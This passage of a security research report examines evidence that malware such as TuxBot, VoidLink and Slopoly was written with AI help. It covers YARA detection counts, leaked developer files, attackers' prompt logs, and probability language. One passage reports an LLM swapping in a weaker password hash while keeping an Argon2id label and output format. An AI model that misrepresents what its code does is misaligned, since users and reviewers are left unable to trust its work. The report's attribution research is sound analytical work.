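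About 60 files also began with a warning that the code was for education and authorised research only. Paganini (2026) writes in *TuxBot v3* that this disclaimer "ended up in every compiled binary". But Unit 42 reports it only at the top of source files, where it would be a comment that compilation would have removed. Someone examining an infected device would not have seen the disclaimer or the model's reasoning.

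#### How much of TuxBot worked

Unit 42 estimates that the version it recovered was "approximately 70% functional", which supports the claim in later summaries that about 30% did not work. Unit 42 does not explain how it reached this figure. It marks 13 of the 24 components whose status it lists (54%) as functional, so the estimate presumably gives more weight to the core features, which mostly worked. The count of 13 may be too high, because it includes a scanner that guesses web passwords, and Unit 42 notes elsewhere that this scanner never reports a successful login to the C2 server.

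Unit 42 traces most of the faults to LLM-assisted development that nobody had properly reviewed. This explanation fits some of them better than others:

- TuxBot had its own file format for exploits, code that takes advantage of security flaws. The program that created these files marked them "TUXE", while the program that read them expected "EXPL" and rejected every one. A model could easily make this mistake if it wrote the two programs separately, but so could two people.
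- Another 16 exploits were complete, but nothing in the code ever called the function that started them.
- Nine encrypted pieces of text came out as nonsense because the developer had changed the key in one place and not in another. This disabled two backup channels to the C2 server. Unit 42 lists it among the errors that the LLM introduced, but forgetting to update a second copy of a key is an ordinary human mistake.

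An analyst with only the compiled program could have found most of these faults and concluded that the work was careless, but not whether a person or a model was responsible. TuxBot also reused a lot of older code from other botnets. Some of its unused code came from those botnets, including an attack address that somebody had copied from another project, so dead code is not always the model's work, even in a project known to be AI-assisted.

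#### TuxBot and Slopoly's "polymorphic" label

TuxBot had a polymorphic engine that never ran, which Unit 42 lists as dead code. The engine is more like Slopoly's unused Jitter function than Slopoly's "polymorphic" label, since X-Force found nothing in Slopoly's client that could have made the client polymorphic.

TuxBot's C2 server contains the closer match to the label. Its comments describe protecting passwords with Argon2id, a well-regarded method, but the code uses a weaker one. The model left a comment explaining that the Argon2id library was missing, so it had substituted something else. But it kept the Argon2id heading and formatted the results to look like Argon2id.

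This is a documented case of an LLM writing a label that overstated what its code did. Mühr's report on Slopoly included no such case. This one makes Mühr's reading of the "polymorphic" comment more believable, but a single case cannot show how often models do this, or whether they do it more often than criminals who want to impress buyers.

### Complex malware in Go and Rust

Anna Pham of Huntress told IT Brew in March 2026 that AI could not yet write complex malware in Go or Rust without a lot of tuning. That was already doubtful as a limit on what models could contribute. FunkSec's Rust ransomware was more than a year old, and The Hacker News' *MuddyWater Targets MENA Organizations* (2026) had covered Group-IB's finding about CHAR in February. Neither program clearly disproves her claim, because the evidence pointed to AI assistance with only parts of each, and CHAR did little more than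 run commands and change folders.

TuxBot is harder to reconcile with Pham's view. Its C2 server, written in Go, had encrypted connections, user accounts and a control panel for paying customers, and most of this worked. The developer relied on an LLM to write server code and was testing the framework in January, two months before Pham spoke. VoidLink, which Kaye gives as an example of malware written fully by AI, was also public by then.

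Pham's point about tuning has held up better. Several of TuxBot's advertised features failed because its developer did not check the model's work carefully. But the necessary tuning was becoming easier. Unit 42's analysts repaired some of the broken features with a few prompts to an LLM, and they think the attackers probably have a corrected version.

Pham was describing what Huntress saw in attacks, where scripts often arrive with their comments intact. Compiling a Go or Rust program removes its comments, so analysts would identify more AI-written scripts than AI-written compiled programs even if attackers were producing both in equal numbers.

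## Arctic Wolf's count of 22,331 suspected AI-written files

X-Force, Check Point and Huntress each read a few programs closely. Arctic Wolf, another security company, turned stylistic evidence of AI authorship into automatic rules and ran them on several malware repositories from February 2025 to February 2026. The rules matched 22,331 different files.

Arctic Wolf wrote its rules for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns of text or bytes. A YARA rule lists the patterns and sets a condition, such as the file containing any two of five phrases. A file either meets the condition or doesn't, so a match comes with no estimate of how likely it is that a model wrote the file.

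### What the rules looked for

Arctic Wolf based its authorship rules on traces its analysts associated with LLMs, including tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emojis and web references left in the code. The ten rules it lists account for 90% of the matches.

| What the rule looks for | Share of matches | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis in batch files and similar scripts | 30% | A model wrote the code |
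| LLM-written Python in packaged programs | 18% | A model wrote the code |
| Emojis in any executable code | 9% | A model wrote the code |
| Code that contacts an LLM while running | 8% | The malware uses a model |
| Access keys for LLM services | 7% | The malware uses a model |
| Leftover model text and disclaimers | 5% | A model wrote the code |
| More comments than code in batch files | 5% | A model wrote the code |
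| Signs of an LLM in remote access trojans built on Microsoft's .NET | 4% | A model wrote the code |
| LLM-written malware for cloud and Linux systems | 3% | A model wrote the code |
| PowerShell in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals | 1% | A model wrote the code |

The two rules about using a model don't indicate whether AI wrote a file. A person can write malware that gets file names or messages from an LLM, and Arctic Wolf mostly saw such malware use LLMs in these ways. These rules produced up to 15% of the matches, and the files that matched them belong in a count of AI-written malware only if they also matched another rule.

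Emojis accounted for 39% of the matches. Symantec's *PureRAT*, an analysis of a phishing campaign, gives one reason for treating them as a sign of AI: models learned to use them from social platforms such as Reddit. But people wrote those posts, and a person could also put emojis in a batch file, a list of commands for Windows to run.

Symantec also had better evidence than emojis, and a rule that matches only emojis would miss it. One batch file had a comment on virtually every step, and a Python script included a reminder to paste in the malicious code. Symantec's Dick O'Brien said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Emojis in PureRAT’s Code Point to AI-Generated Malware Campaign* that attackers sometimes leave notes for themselves but hardly ever write a full sentence.

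The comment rule requires a file to have more comments than code. It would miss most LLM-written code, which averaged only 17% as much comment as code in Rashidi's tests. The rule would also flag OmegaRAT, which predates LLMs, if it covered OmegaRAT's language.

### Why citation markers are stronger evidence

The most convincing trace in Arctic Wolf's collection is the marker [citation:N], where N is a number. DeepSeek's chatbot can search the web before answering, and NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), a page about one of DeepSeek's models, reproduces the instructions for this mode. The model receives numbered search results and must cite them in exactly this form, beside the passages they support. When the answer is a program, the markers can end up in the code.

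A person might type an emoji for decoration but would have no reason to type a reference to a numbered list that exists only in a chat, so such a marker almost rules out that someone wrote the passage by hand.

It is weaker evidence that the model was DeepSeek. The instructions are public, so anyone who runs a model can reuse them. OpenAI's guide *Citation formatting* also shows that developers can design their own citation labels, so another product could use the same one.

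A marker also doesn't show how much of the file came from the chatbot, and neither did KONNI's UUID comment. Arctic Wolf interprets the markers mainly as a sign that attackers use AI for research and put the results in their code.

Some markers were in the executable code, not just in comments. A marker there would normally make a Python script fail, so some of these authors may never have run what they copied. A few other scripts failed immediately because they tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program that steals passwords, as if it were a Python library.

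Arctic Wolf does not say how many files contained citation markers. The markers probably fall under the rule for leftover text, which produced 5% of the matches and also covers disclaimers. People write disclaimers too, as the "educational" label on Darktrace's script showed, so even that 5% probably includes both strong and weak evidence of AI authorship.

File names are harder to interpret. In a set of files that Arctic Wolf reviewed by hand, more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_". Arctic Wolf attributes this to attackers keeping the name under which they exported the code. But malware writers also use the names of popular AI products as bait or disguise. One sample, deepseek_rootkit, used DeepSeek's name in its log and installation folders. A chatbot may have labeled its own work that way, or the attacker may have chosen the name.

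### The missing error rate

Arctic Wolf published no error rate for its rules. Outsiders cannot measure the rate because the company gives only each rule's name and a short description, not its text. It also does not say how many files it searched, which matters because even an accurate rule produces many false matches in a large repository. If a rule wrongly flagged one file in 1,000, a search of ten million human-written files would return 10,000 false matches.

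Arctic Wolf's count starts in February 2025, so it has no baseline from malware written before ChatGPT's release. As with AI detectors, testing on such malware would have helped estimate how often the method wrongly flags human-written files. The late start also weakens Arctic Wolf's claim that DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, caused a surge. The monthly count rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, but there are no figures from before the release for comparison. The February figure may also be low because the count started partway through the month.

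At the time of collection, 39% of the files had no detections from signature-based antivirus products, and only 16% had 40 or more. Arctic Wolf takes the 39% figure as a sign that much of the malware is new in structure. It may instead have mistakenly counted some harmless scripts with emojis in them, and it does not explain how it ruled this out.

Checking a random sample by hand would have helped with both problems. Arctic Wolf examined 92 scripts, but chose them to cover several programming languages, unusual behaviour and distinctive clues about who wrote them. Choosing scripts this way is suited to finding interesting malware, and it turned up NyxStealer, a working password stealer that its developers had taken through six generations. But the resulting sample can't be used to estimate what share of the other 22,239 files a model wrote.

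Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* shows why such checks matter. Sophos reviewed a year of customers' cases tagged "AI activity" and kept the 34 that were tagged correctly. Nearly all of those involved fake versions of AI sites and software, so even the correct tags mostly had little to do with who wrote the code.

The rules must also have missed some AI-written malware, because an attacker can delete comments and emojis or compile the program. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) warns that AI-assisted development is not always obvious from the finished product. The count could be too high or too low, and Arctic Wolf has published nothing that shows which.

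### Whether the rules would catch Slopoly

Slopoly would probably not match most of these rules. X-Force reported no emojis, citation markers or disclaimers in it, and no sign that it contacted a model while running. Its comments were "extensive", but the rule about comments applies to batch files, and X-Force did not say that Slopoly had more comments than code.

The WormGPT rule is the only listed rule that mentions PowerShell. Slopoly might match it, depending on which patterns Arctic Wolf chose. None of the listed rules covers Slopoly's accurate variable names, error handling or unused Jitter function, understandably, since YARA can find a fixed phrase far more easily than it can check whether a name is accurate.

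A failure to match would be almost no evidence that a person wrote Slopoly. It would show only that X-Force relied on features that are hard to turn into a simple pattern. A YARA rule based on the "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" comment would be easy to write, but it would find more copies of Slopoly, not AI-written code in general.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

Arctic Wolf concluded that AI-assisted malware had become a routine part of attackers' work. Only 12 of Unit 42's 405 samples turned up on customers' computers, which seems to be evidence against this. McBroom concluded that most AI-enabled malware was research code, material for testing defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding.

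Arctic Wolf counted files in repositories, whereas Unit 42 checked whether particular files had reached its customers. Unit 42 also defined its subject very broadly, including any sample where AI played a part in the malware, its delivery or its branding, such as a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name.

The 12 files are therefore not 12 cases of AI-written malware. Eight were FunkSec's ransomware, which several companies think was written with the help of an AI model. One was a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 organisations, and McBroom describes no use of AI in it. Another was in the collection because attackers had delivered it with AI-themed bait.

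#### What the telemetry could not show

McBroom published the analysis on 25 August 2026, but the records from customers' computers covered only December 2024 to June 2025. That period overlaps with about five months of Arctic Wolf's search and ends well before the Slopoly attack. The records could not include any sample that attackers first used after June 2025. McBroom gives no dates for the 405 samples, so readers cannot tell how many were first used after that.

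Unit 42 used hashes to look for exact copies. This method works well for malware that attackers send unchanged to many victims, but badly for a one-off script like the one Huntress recovered, or for malware like Slopoly, whose builder probably gave each copy its own settings. A widely used AI-written backdoor could look rare if every victim received a slightly different file.

The records show that during seven months, Unit 42 found no exact copies of about 97% of the samples on its customers' computers. Those files might have reached other companies' customers, or the same customers later, so McBroom goes too far in writing that they "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal".

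#### Detailed logging as a sign of test code

McBroom lists verbose debug logging "that no operational threat actor would leave enabled" among the features that many of the research samples shared. Slopoly is a counterexample, since it kept a detailed log during a real ransomware attack. This holds even if the group was trying Slopoly out, as X-Force suspected, because the victim was real.

Another example is the PureRAT campaign, in which Symantec found scripts with debug messages for each stage of their work, such as the number of bytes injected into another program. The attackers were using the scripts against real targets.

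McBroom also treats a single upload from a security research organisation as typical of research code. X-Force's upload of a redacted copy of Slopoly would fit that description, and the copy's hash would differ from the original's. Unit 42's method could easily have placed a script from a real ransomware attack among the 97%.

Most code that logs heavily and targets only the developer's own computer is probably for testing, so both features are still of some use. But detailed logging is a less reliable sign of testing when attackers can easily produce tools with AI, because a model may add it without being asked and a careless attacker may not remove it.

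### Linking AI-written malware to a group

Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known groups. It concludes that the overwhelming majority came from unknown or less skilled attackers. "Unknown" is the safer description, because skilled attackers can also go unidentified. The figure may also be low because AI-written malware is harder to trace to its users, a problem that both Arctic Wolf and X-Force expect to grow.

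Arctic Wolf reasons that models leave their own habits in code, whoever is using them. A state-backed group and a petty criminal who ask the same model for a backdoor may get similar results, so style no longer separates them. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) supports the claim that models leave habits. It examined programs by four LLMs in four languages and found consistent traces of the model that wrote them, as Tihanyi and colleagues had in JavaScript. Because millions of people can use the same model, these traces do not by themselves show who used it.

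X-Force is more concerned about how quickly attackers can make new malware. In IBM's report, Mühr predicts a rise in "ephemeral malware", which attackers use once and then rewrite. Analysts often link two attacks because the same private malware appears in both. If a new backdoor takes minutes to make, a group has less reason to reuse the old one, and analysts lose that link. Mühr adds that many similar C2 clients will be hard to trace to a single developer. SC Media says the script that Huntress recovered defeats antivirus software that looks for known files, because the script is a one-off.

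AI-written code can still contain clues about the person who asked for it. Arctic Wolf grouped its samples by the language of their comments and text, and found the most mature tools among the Russian-language ones. The instructions that NVIDIA reproduces are for DeepSeek's model to answer in the language of the question unless the user asks for another, so the comments may well be in the attacker's own language. The language narrows the search for the attacker, but an attacker can ask for comments in any language.

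Details that the attacker chose are more useful for attribution. Symantec placed the PureRAT attacker in Vietnam partly because of Vietnamese comments, but also because the passwords ended in "@dev.vn" and one seemed to contain a respelling of Hoàn Kiếm, a district of Hanoi. The attacker probably chose the passwords, even if a model wrote the scripts.

The Slopoly case shows how much investigators still rely on older malware. X-Force identified Hive0163 as the attacker from the other malware in the intrusion. If the group had replaced all of it with scripts made for that one victim, X-Force would have had to rely on servers, ransom notes and the attackers' working habits, and would have learned very little from Slopoly itself.

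## VoidLink: proof from the developer's own files

Analysts rarely obtain development records, such as prompts, plans and the files that coding tools save. The best-documented exception is VoidLink, Linux malware whose developer accidentally left the project's files where researchers could download them.

### The first assessment

VoidLink is a C2 framework for attacking Linux servers, especially cloud servers. Its implant, the part that runs on a victim's machine, identifies the cloud provider, looks for security software and behaves more cautiously if it finds any. It can install rootkits, which hide the malware's files, processes and network connections from administrators. Attackers control it through a web dashboard with a builder and 37 plugins, some of which steal passwords.

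Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) described VoidLink as far more advanced than typical Linux malware. The researchers credited it to "developers", in the plural, who were proficient in several programming languages and knew operating systems in depth. They did not mention AI. In March, Check Point Research acknowledged that it had at first thought a coordinated team had probably built VoidLink over several months.

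The researchers also took VoidLink's thorough documentation as a sign that its makers meant to sell it. A week later, they described such documentation as typical of AI. X-Force counted Slopoly's extensive comments as a sign of AI, but the VoidLink case shows that experts can easily read the same feature as a sign of a commercial product.

### What the exposed files prove

VoidLink's developer had left a folder on a server open, so anyone could list and copy its files. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, describes the contents: source code, planning documents, test reports, and files produced by TRAE, a ByteDance code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The researchers now concluded that AI had written VoidLink "almost entirely", probably under one person's direction.

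#### The TRAE files

TRAE automatically saves key parts of what a developer tells its assistant. In one saved file, written in Chinese, the developer pointed the assistant to a document about the design of a C2 system and to a small existing codebase, and asked for a summary of the architecture and a technical roadmap.

The files prove that the developer used a model on the project, which no feature of the code could have proved. Whether the model wrote the code remains unproven, because the developer asked for a design and a plan in the surviving instructions, and the researchers did not have the full conversation.

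#### The plans

The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams. A Core team would write in the programming language Zig, an Arsenal team in C and a Backend team in Go. Together, the documents cover more than 30 weeks and divide the work into sprints, short periods in which a team completes a fixed list of tasks.

The researchers changed their first assessment because they had watched VoidLink grow much faster than the schedule in the plans allowed. Taken at face value, the plans would have confirmed that assessment. The researchers attributed the plans to a model because the documents were highly structured, consistently formatted and exceptionally detailed.

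That is stylistic evidence again, and project managers write structured documents too. The TRAE file independently supports it, since it records a request for such a roadmap. But even if a model certainly wrote the plan, it would show only what somebody intended to build, and human programmers could have carried it out.

#### The test record

According to a test record dated 4 December, a week after the earliest plan, VoidLink was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write and test. Somebody had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then, so the developer's own files are not the only evidence for the early date.

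The record is strong evidence that people did not type most of the code that week, but weaker evidence that all 88,000 lines were new, because the developer started from existing code. The researchers describe that code as minimal and think the model rewrote it completely, but they do not say how large it was or whether the 88,000 lines include copied libraries.

In February 2026, Cisco Talos reported that attackers had been using VoidLink against victims since September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. Talos assessed that those attacks used version 1.0, whereas the leaked documents concern version 2.0. If so, the work done that week in November was a rewrite of a working product, and Check Point Research went too far in writing that one person had probably taken VoidLink from concept to working malware in less than a week. Such a rewrite would still be very hard to complete in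 a week without an AI model.

The 30-week estimate is also a poor measure of the time saved. In March, Check Point Research wrote that VoidLink would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks but had taken less than one week. The estimate came from the plans, which a model had probably written, and nobody checked it against a real team. Samples in the January analysis also still had an incomplete system for passing messages between infected machines, so the work was not finished on 4 December.

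#### The coding rules

The planning documents included rules for how the code should look, down to the header at the top of each file. The source code matched these rules so closely that the researchers had little doubt it followed those exact instructions.

This connects the documents to the malware. Without it, the plans might have been an abandoned idea, or the developer might have generated them after finishing the code. It doesn't show whether a person or a model followed the rules, since companies give human programmers similar ones. Near-perfect compliance across a large project would suggest a model, because people tend to stop following such rules when they are in a hurry. But the researchers published only examples, without a measure of how consistently the code complied.

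#### The reconstruction

The researchers then gave the leaked documents to a model in the standard version of TRAE and had it carry out the plan sprint by sprint. The model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

The test shows that a model could build something like VoidLink from these documents, so the developer did not need three teams. The test is more realistic than BleepingComputer's test on TA547's script because it used the developer's own documents, while BleepingComputer's journalists wrote their own request.

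The resemblance cannot show that VoidLink was developed in the same way. Detailed specifications push any author towards the same result, and the researchers partly attribute the resemblance to how little room the documents left for interpretation. They give no similarity score and did not ask human programmers to follow the same plan. The results they illustrate come from the first two sprints.

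#### How the evidence fits together

None of these records alone proves that a model wrote VoidLink, but together they are much stronger evidence than Slopoly's tidy comments and names. If no model wrote the code, a human team would have had to complete months of scheduled work in about a week, follow the written rules closely, and leave an AI editor's files beside the source code for some other reason.

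The number of people involved is less certain. The January report says "a single individual" was likely responsible, while the March report omits "likely". The leaked files, as the researchers describe them, do not show how many people used the editor. In February, Cisco Talos wrote that development seemed to be split among teams.

### The signs that the first analysis missed

Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before the disclosure, estimated a 70–80% probability of AI assistance based on the malware samples alone. Yet in March, Check Point Research wrote that AI's part in VoidLink had been "invisible" until the leak.

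Sysdig's analysts cited several signs of AI use: debug messages with identical formatting in every module, the placeholder name "John Doe", and version labels that all ended in "_v3". They also saw human expertise in the technically precise Chinese comments and the deep knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They concluded that a skilled developer had probably designed the system personally and used AI for routine code.

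They were right that a model was involved but probably underestimated how much it did. They do not explain how they arrived at 70–80%, and one correct judgement is not enough to tell whether such percentages are reliable.

The Chinese comments turned out to be poor evidence of a human author. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examined a separate leak of source code for VoidLink's rootkits, also annotated in Chinese. Its researchers took the comments as a sign that a model had written them, because they explained steps any kernel developer would understand. Other comments labelled successive attempts at a problem "Approach 1" and "Approach 2", much as a model does when working through options.

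The leak was reliably tied to VoidLink. Elastic's researchers linked it to the same attackers through the Chinese comments and the use of Alibaba's cloud service, and a server address in the leak matches the C2 address that Sysdig extracted from VoidLink samples.

Elastic Security Labs nevertheless concluded that a model had not created VoidLink on its own. It cited real server addresses, modules compiled for particular versions of Linux, and ten successive versions of one program, which it took as evidence of human testing. The addresses and the choice of targets suggest a person with practical aims. The ten versions are less conclusive, because a coding agent that can run its own tests might also produce a series of versions.

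The compiled implant also contained clues. After the disclosure, Downing pointed out in *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, that the implant's start-up messages numbered its phases up to 8 but skipped 7 and used 5 twice. Downing attributes this to a model writing the parts in response to separate prompts, with nobody keeping the numbering consistent. A programmer who added and removed steps could make the same mistake.

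The file that Downing examined has the same SHA-256 hash as one that Check Point Research listed on 13 January. Check Point's researchers therefore already had the phase labels when they credited VoidLink to skilled developers. They may not have noticed the odd numbering, or they may have attributed it to unfinished work, since they thought many of the samples were development builds. Downing already knew that VoidLink had been made with AI, which makes such patterns much easier to find.

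VoidLink had signs of AI, but experts published a long analysis of it without reporting any. Its quality had persuaded them that a team was responsible. A malware report that does not mention AI is therefore very weak evidence that people wrote the code.

The case also casts doubt on the opposite inference. Mühr regarded Slopoly's exaggerated label as typical of AI-generated software and its mediocre quality as a sign of a weaker model. But analysts mostly learn that malware is AI-written when a careless author leaves obvious traces, so their idea of typical AI-written malware is probably based on careless work. Their collections may also contain better AI-written malware that they have attributed to human teams. Check Point Research raised this possibility, asking how many other sophisticated frameworks were built with AI but left no such records.

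### AI involvement as the default assumption

Based on VoidLink, Check Point Research advised analysts on 29 March 2026 to treat AI involvement in malware development as "a default working assumption", even when they see no sign of it. In the report's summary, it advised them only to consider AI "a possibility from the outset".

The stronger version is reasonable advice for defenders. A company that assumes attackers use AI will expect a new version of the malware within days. It will also avoid the researchers' own mistake of concluding that a large, polished program must come from a large organisation.

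If analysts label every new program AI-assisted before opening it, however, the label cannot distinguish one program from another, and nothing in the code could prove it wrong. A later count of those labels would reflect the assumption rather than evidence from the samples. "Involvement" is also broad, covering both a chatbot that corrected one error and a model that wrote everything.

VoidLink does not show how common AI-written malware is. The researchers learned about it because one developer made a mistake, and according to the same report, most users of criminal forums still type simple, unstructured requests into chatbots.

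By default, an analyst would assume that Slopoly, like any other backdoor from 2026, was made with some AI assistance. That could raise the analyst's starting probability, but only the script itself, or records of how someone made it, could show that a model wrote most of it. The researchers did not rely on the assumption when they analyzed KONNI's backdoor, which they judged by a leftover comment.

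### Prompt logs from attackers' own machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos described another kind of direct record, the prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep on the computer where they run. These logs can contain both what the attacker asked for and what the model did, whereas VoidLink's files preserved only parts of the developer's instructions.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the researchers found the files after attackers accidentally exposed them online. Cisco Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but does not say how many logs or attackers it covers. Of its ten case studies, four concern writing malicious software, two concern expanding criminal operations, and four concern searching for security flaws, which in some cases may have been legitimate work.

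The amount of evidence varies widely between cases. Five sessions document the building of a bulk-email system, and 64 record one person testing websites for weaknesses. In another case, two sessions contain more than 4,200 actions by the AI assistant.

Logs like these can show parts of a program's history that analysts otherwise have to guess at. In the bulk-email case, the model spent much of its time repairing faults that its earlier changes had caused. A similar log for Slopoly would show whether a revision removed the call to its Jitter function or the call never existed.

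Finding AI logs beside malware is not enough to show that AI generated it, though. One attacker used hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and had AI tools throughout the same server environment. But the recovered conversations concerned other work, and Cisco Talos wrote that they did not directly connect AI to the mining tools.

In another case, the researchers had only an attacker's standing instructions to the AI and the tools that resulted. The tools' source code contained inaccurate labels and features that did not work as advertised. This resembles Slopoly's "polymorphic" label, and, as with TuxBot's misleading comments, other evidence shows that somebody used a model on the project. But without the attacker's conversation with the AI, nobody can tell which of them wrote the exaggerations.

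Such records occasionally turn up on a victim's machine. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who ran AI agents on someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

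These collections come from attackers who made mistakes, so they cannot show what share of attackers use AI. They also would not normally include conversations on a chatbot's website, because the provider stores those in the user's account.

### Which records would settle Slopoly's authorship

The most useful record would be a log from before the attack showing a model producing Slopoly's text, including distinctive parts such as the "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client" comment and the unused Jitter function. If the model's output matched most of the script, the log would establish that the script was AI-generated as well as AI-assisted.

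| Record | Where researchers have found one | What it could show about Slopoly |
|---|---|---|
| A log of prompts and replies | Attackers' machines, and a server that an attacker had broken into | Which passages a model wrote, and in answer to what request |
| Files saved by an AI coding tool | VoidLink's exposed folder | That the developer used a model on the project, though not for which lines |
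| Dated plans and coding rules | VoidLink's exposed folder | Whether the script followed them, but not who wrote it |
| Successive versions of the source code | The leak of VoidLink's rootkits | How quickly the script grew, and when the Jitter function appeared |

A log could also prove X-Force wrong by showing that a person had pasted a finished backdoor into a chatbot and asked it only to add comments.

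X-Force was unlikely to find any of this on the infected server, because attackers normally put only the finished malware there. The builder might have helped if it had come with its source code and development files. A company that runs a commercial model might have a record of the conversation, but X-Force did not know which company to ask.

Mühr cites none of these records for Slopoly in IBM's report. Mühr mentions VoidLink as an example of more advanced uses of AI, but doesn't mention that researchers had the developer's own files as evidence.

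## How probable "likely" is

Mühr uses "likely", "strongly suggests" and "strong indicator" in judging Slopoly to be AI-generated, but IBM's report doesn't define these terms or give a percentage.

IBM does not appear to define its probability words anywhere else. The "About us" page of the *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* describes the team's work but contains no scale of probability words, and web searches found no IBM page with one.

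X-Force does not seem to have used a fixed scale for such words in the past either. In 2024, Mühr and Fasulo analysed phishing emails from Hive0137, a group that distributes malware. They first wrote that LLMs were "likely" creating the emails, and further down that there was "a high likelihood" of this. Intelligence agencies assign those two expressions different probability ranges.

### The scales that intelligence agencies use

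The best-known scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, issued the directive to set rules for their written analysis. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
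|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The UK scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so it has no word for a probability of 77%. British analysts use words instead of exact percentages because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look too precise.

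On either scale, a judgment of "likely" has a substantial chance of being wrong. If X-Force used the word in the American sense, it allowed a 20–45% chance that Slopoly was not AI-generated.

As a private team, X-Force does not have to follow either standard, but some of its peers publish their definitions. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* includes a chart of the ICD 203 terms. Government analysts do not always keep to the scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the scale, and considers it restrictive and cumbersome.

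#### Probability and confidence

Both governments separate the probability of a claim from the analyst's confidence in the evidence behind it. For example, someone could estimate a coin's chance of heads at 50% with high confidence after thousands of tosses, or with very little confidence after hearing one rumour about the coin. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

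The US rules followed the flawed 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to the National Intelligence University, contained confidence statements that it did not explain. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well intelligence agencies express uncertainty.

Mühr gives no confidence level for the judgement on Slopoly. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts ODNI's definitions for cybersecurity, reserves high confidence for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources with few gaps. X-Force had one script and no builder, so its judgement would not meet that standard.

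ICD 203 also tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, to name findings that would change their judgement. Mühr does neither for Slopoly's authorship. The UK guidance warns against words like "might" that hint at a judgement without making it clear. Mühr's comment that the unused Jitter function "may have been" the result of LLM-assisted development has this problem, since "may" could mean a 5% or a 60% chance.

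### Bayes' rule and a worked example

"Likely" describes how probable a claim is after an analyst has considered all the evidence. "Strong indicator" more naturally describes how far one piece of evidence should change the analyst's mind. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

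The odds that malware is AI-written, before considering the evidence, come from the base rate, the share of comparable malware that is AI-written. For example, a base rate of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is how often a feature appears in AI-written code divided by how often it appears in human-written code.

Researchers have measured few of these ratios. Rashidi's figures for error handling give a ratio of almost 4, though the ratio for complete backdoors is probably lower.

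A test in X-Force's 2024 work helps estimate one half of such a ratio. Mühr and Fasulo had found a Python script with extensive Russian comments and thought an LLM had probably written it. They asked an LLM for a script that did the same job and got similar comments. This suggests that AI-written scripts often contain such comments, but the test did not measure how often people write them, which also affects the ratio.

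The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose investigators collect 1,000 new backdoors, 300 written by models and 700 by people. Suppose also that 40% of the AI-written backdoors and 10% of the human-written ones have all the tidy features that X-Force listed: comments, logging, error handling and accurate names. The likelihood ratio for the whole set of features is then 4. Models wrote 120 of the tidy backdoors and people wrote 70, so the probability that a model wrote any one of them is 120 out of 190, or 63%.

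Suppose that 30% of the tidy AI-written backdoors falsely call themselves "polymorphic", compared with 10% of the tidy human-written ones, a ratio of 3. That leaves 36 AI-written backdoors and 7 human-written ones, so the probability that such a backdoor is AI-written rises to 84%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the odds by each ratio, so 3 to 7 becomes 12 to 7 and then 36 to 7.

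The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | After the tidy features (ratio 4) | After the false label (further ratio 3) | ICD 203 term for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 57% | Likely |
| 30% | 63% | 84% | Very likely |
| 60% | 86% | 95% | On the border of "almost certain" |

The final figures also depend on the ratios. If the ratios were 2 and 1.5 instead of 4 and 3, the figures would be 25%, 56% and 82%. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything they saw in Slopoly and still disagree about whether a model probably wrote it.

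Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose 20% of AI-written scripts contain leftover chatbot text and human-written scripts almost never do. Finding no such text would give a ratio of 0.8, since 80% of AI-written scripts and nearly all human-written ones lack it. With a 30% base rate, this would lower the final probability from 84% to 80%.

#### Counting one clue four times

An analyst might instead give each of the four tidy features its own ratio of 4 and multiply them, for a combined ratio of 256. Even with a base rate of 10%, the probability of AI authorship would then be 97%, compared with 31% when the features count once as a group with a ratio of 4.

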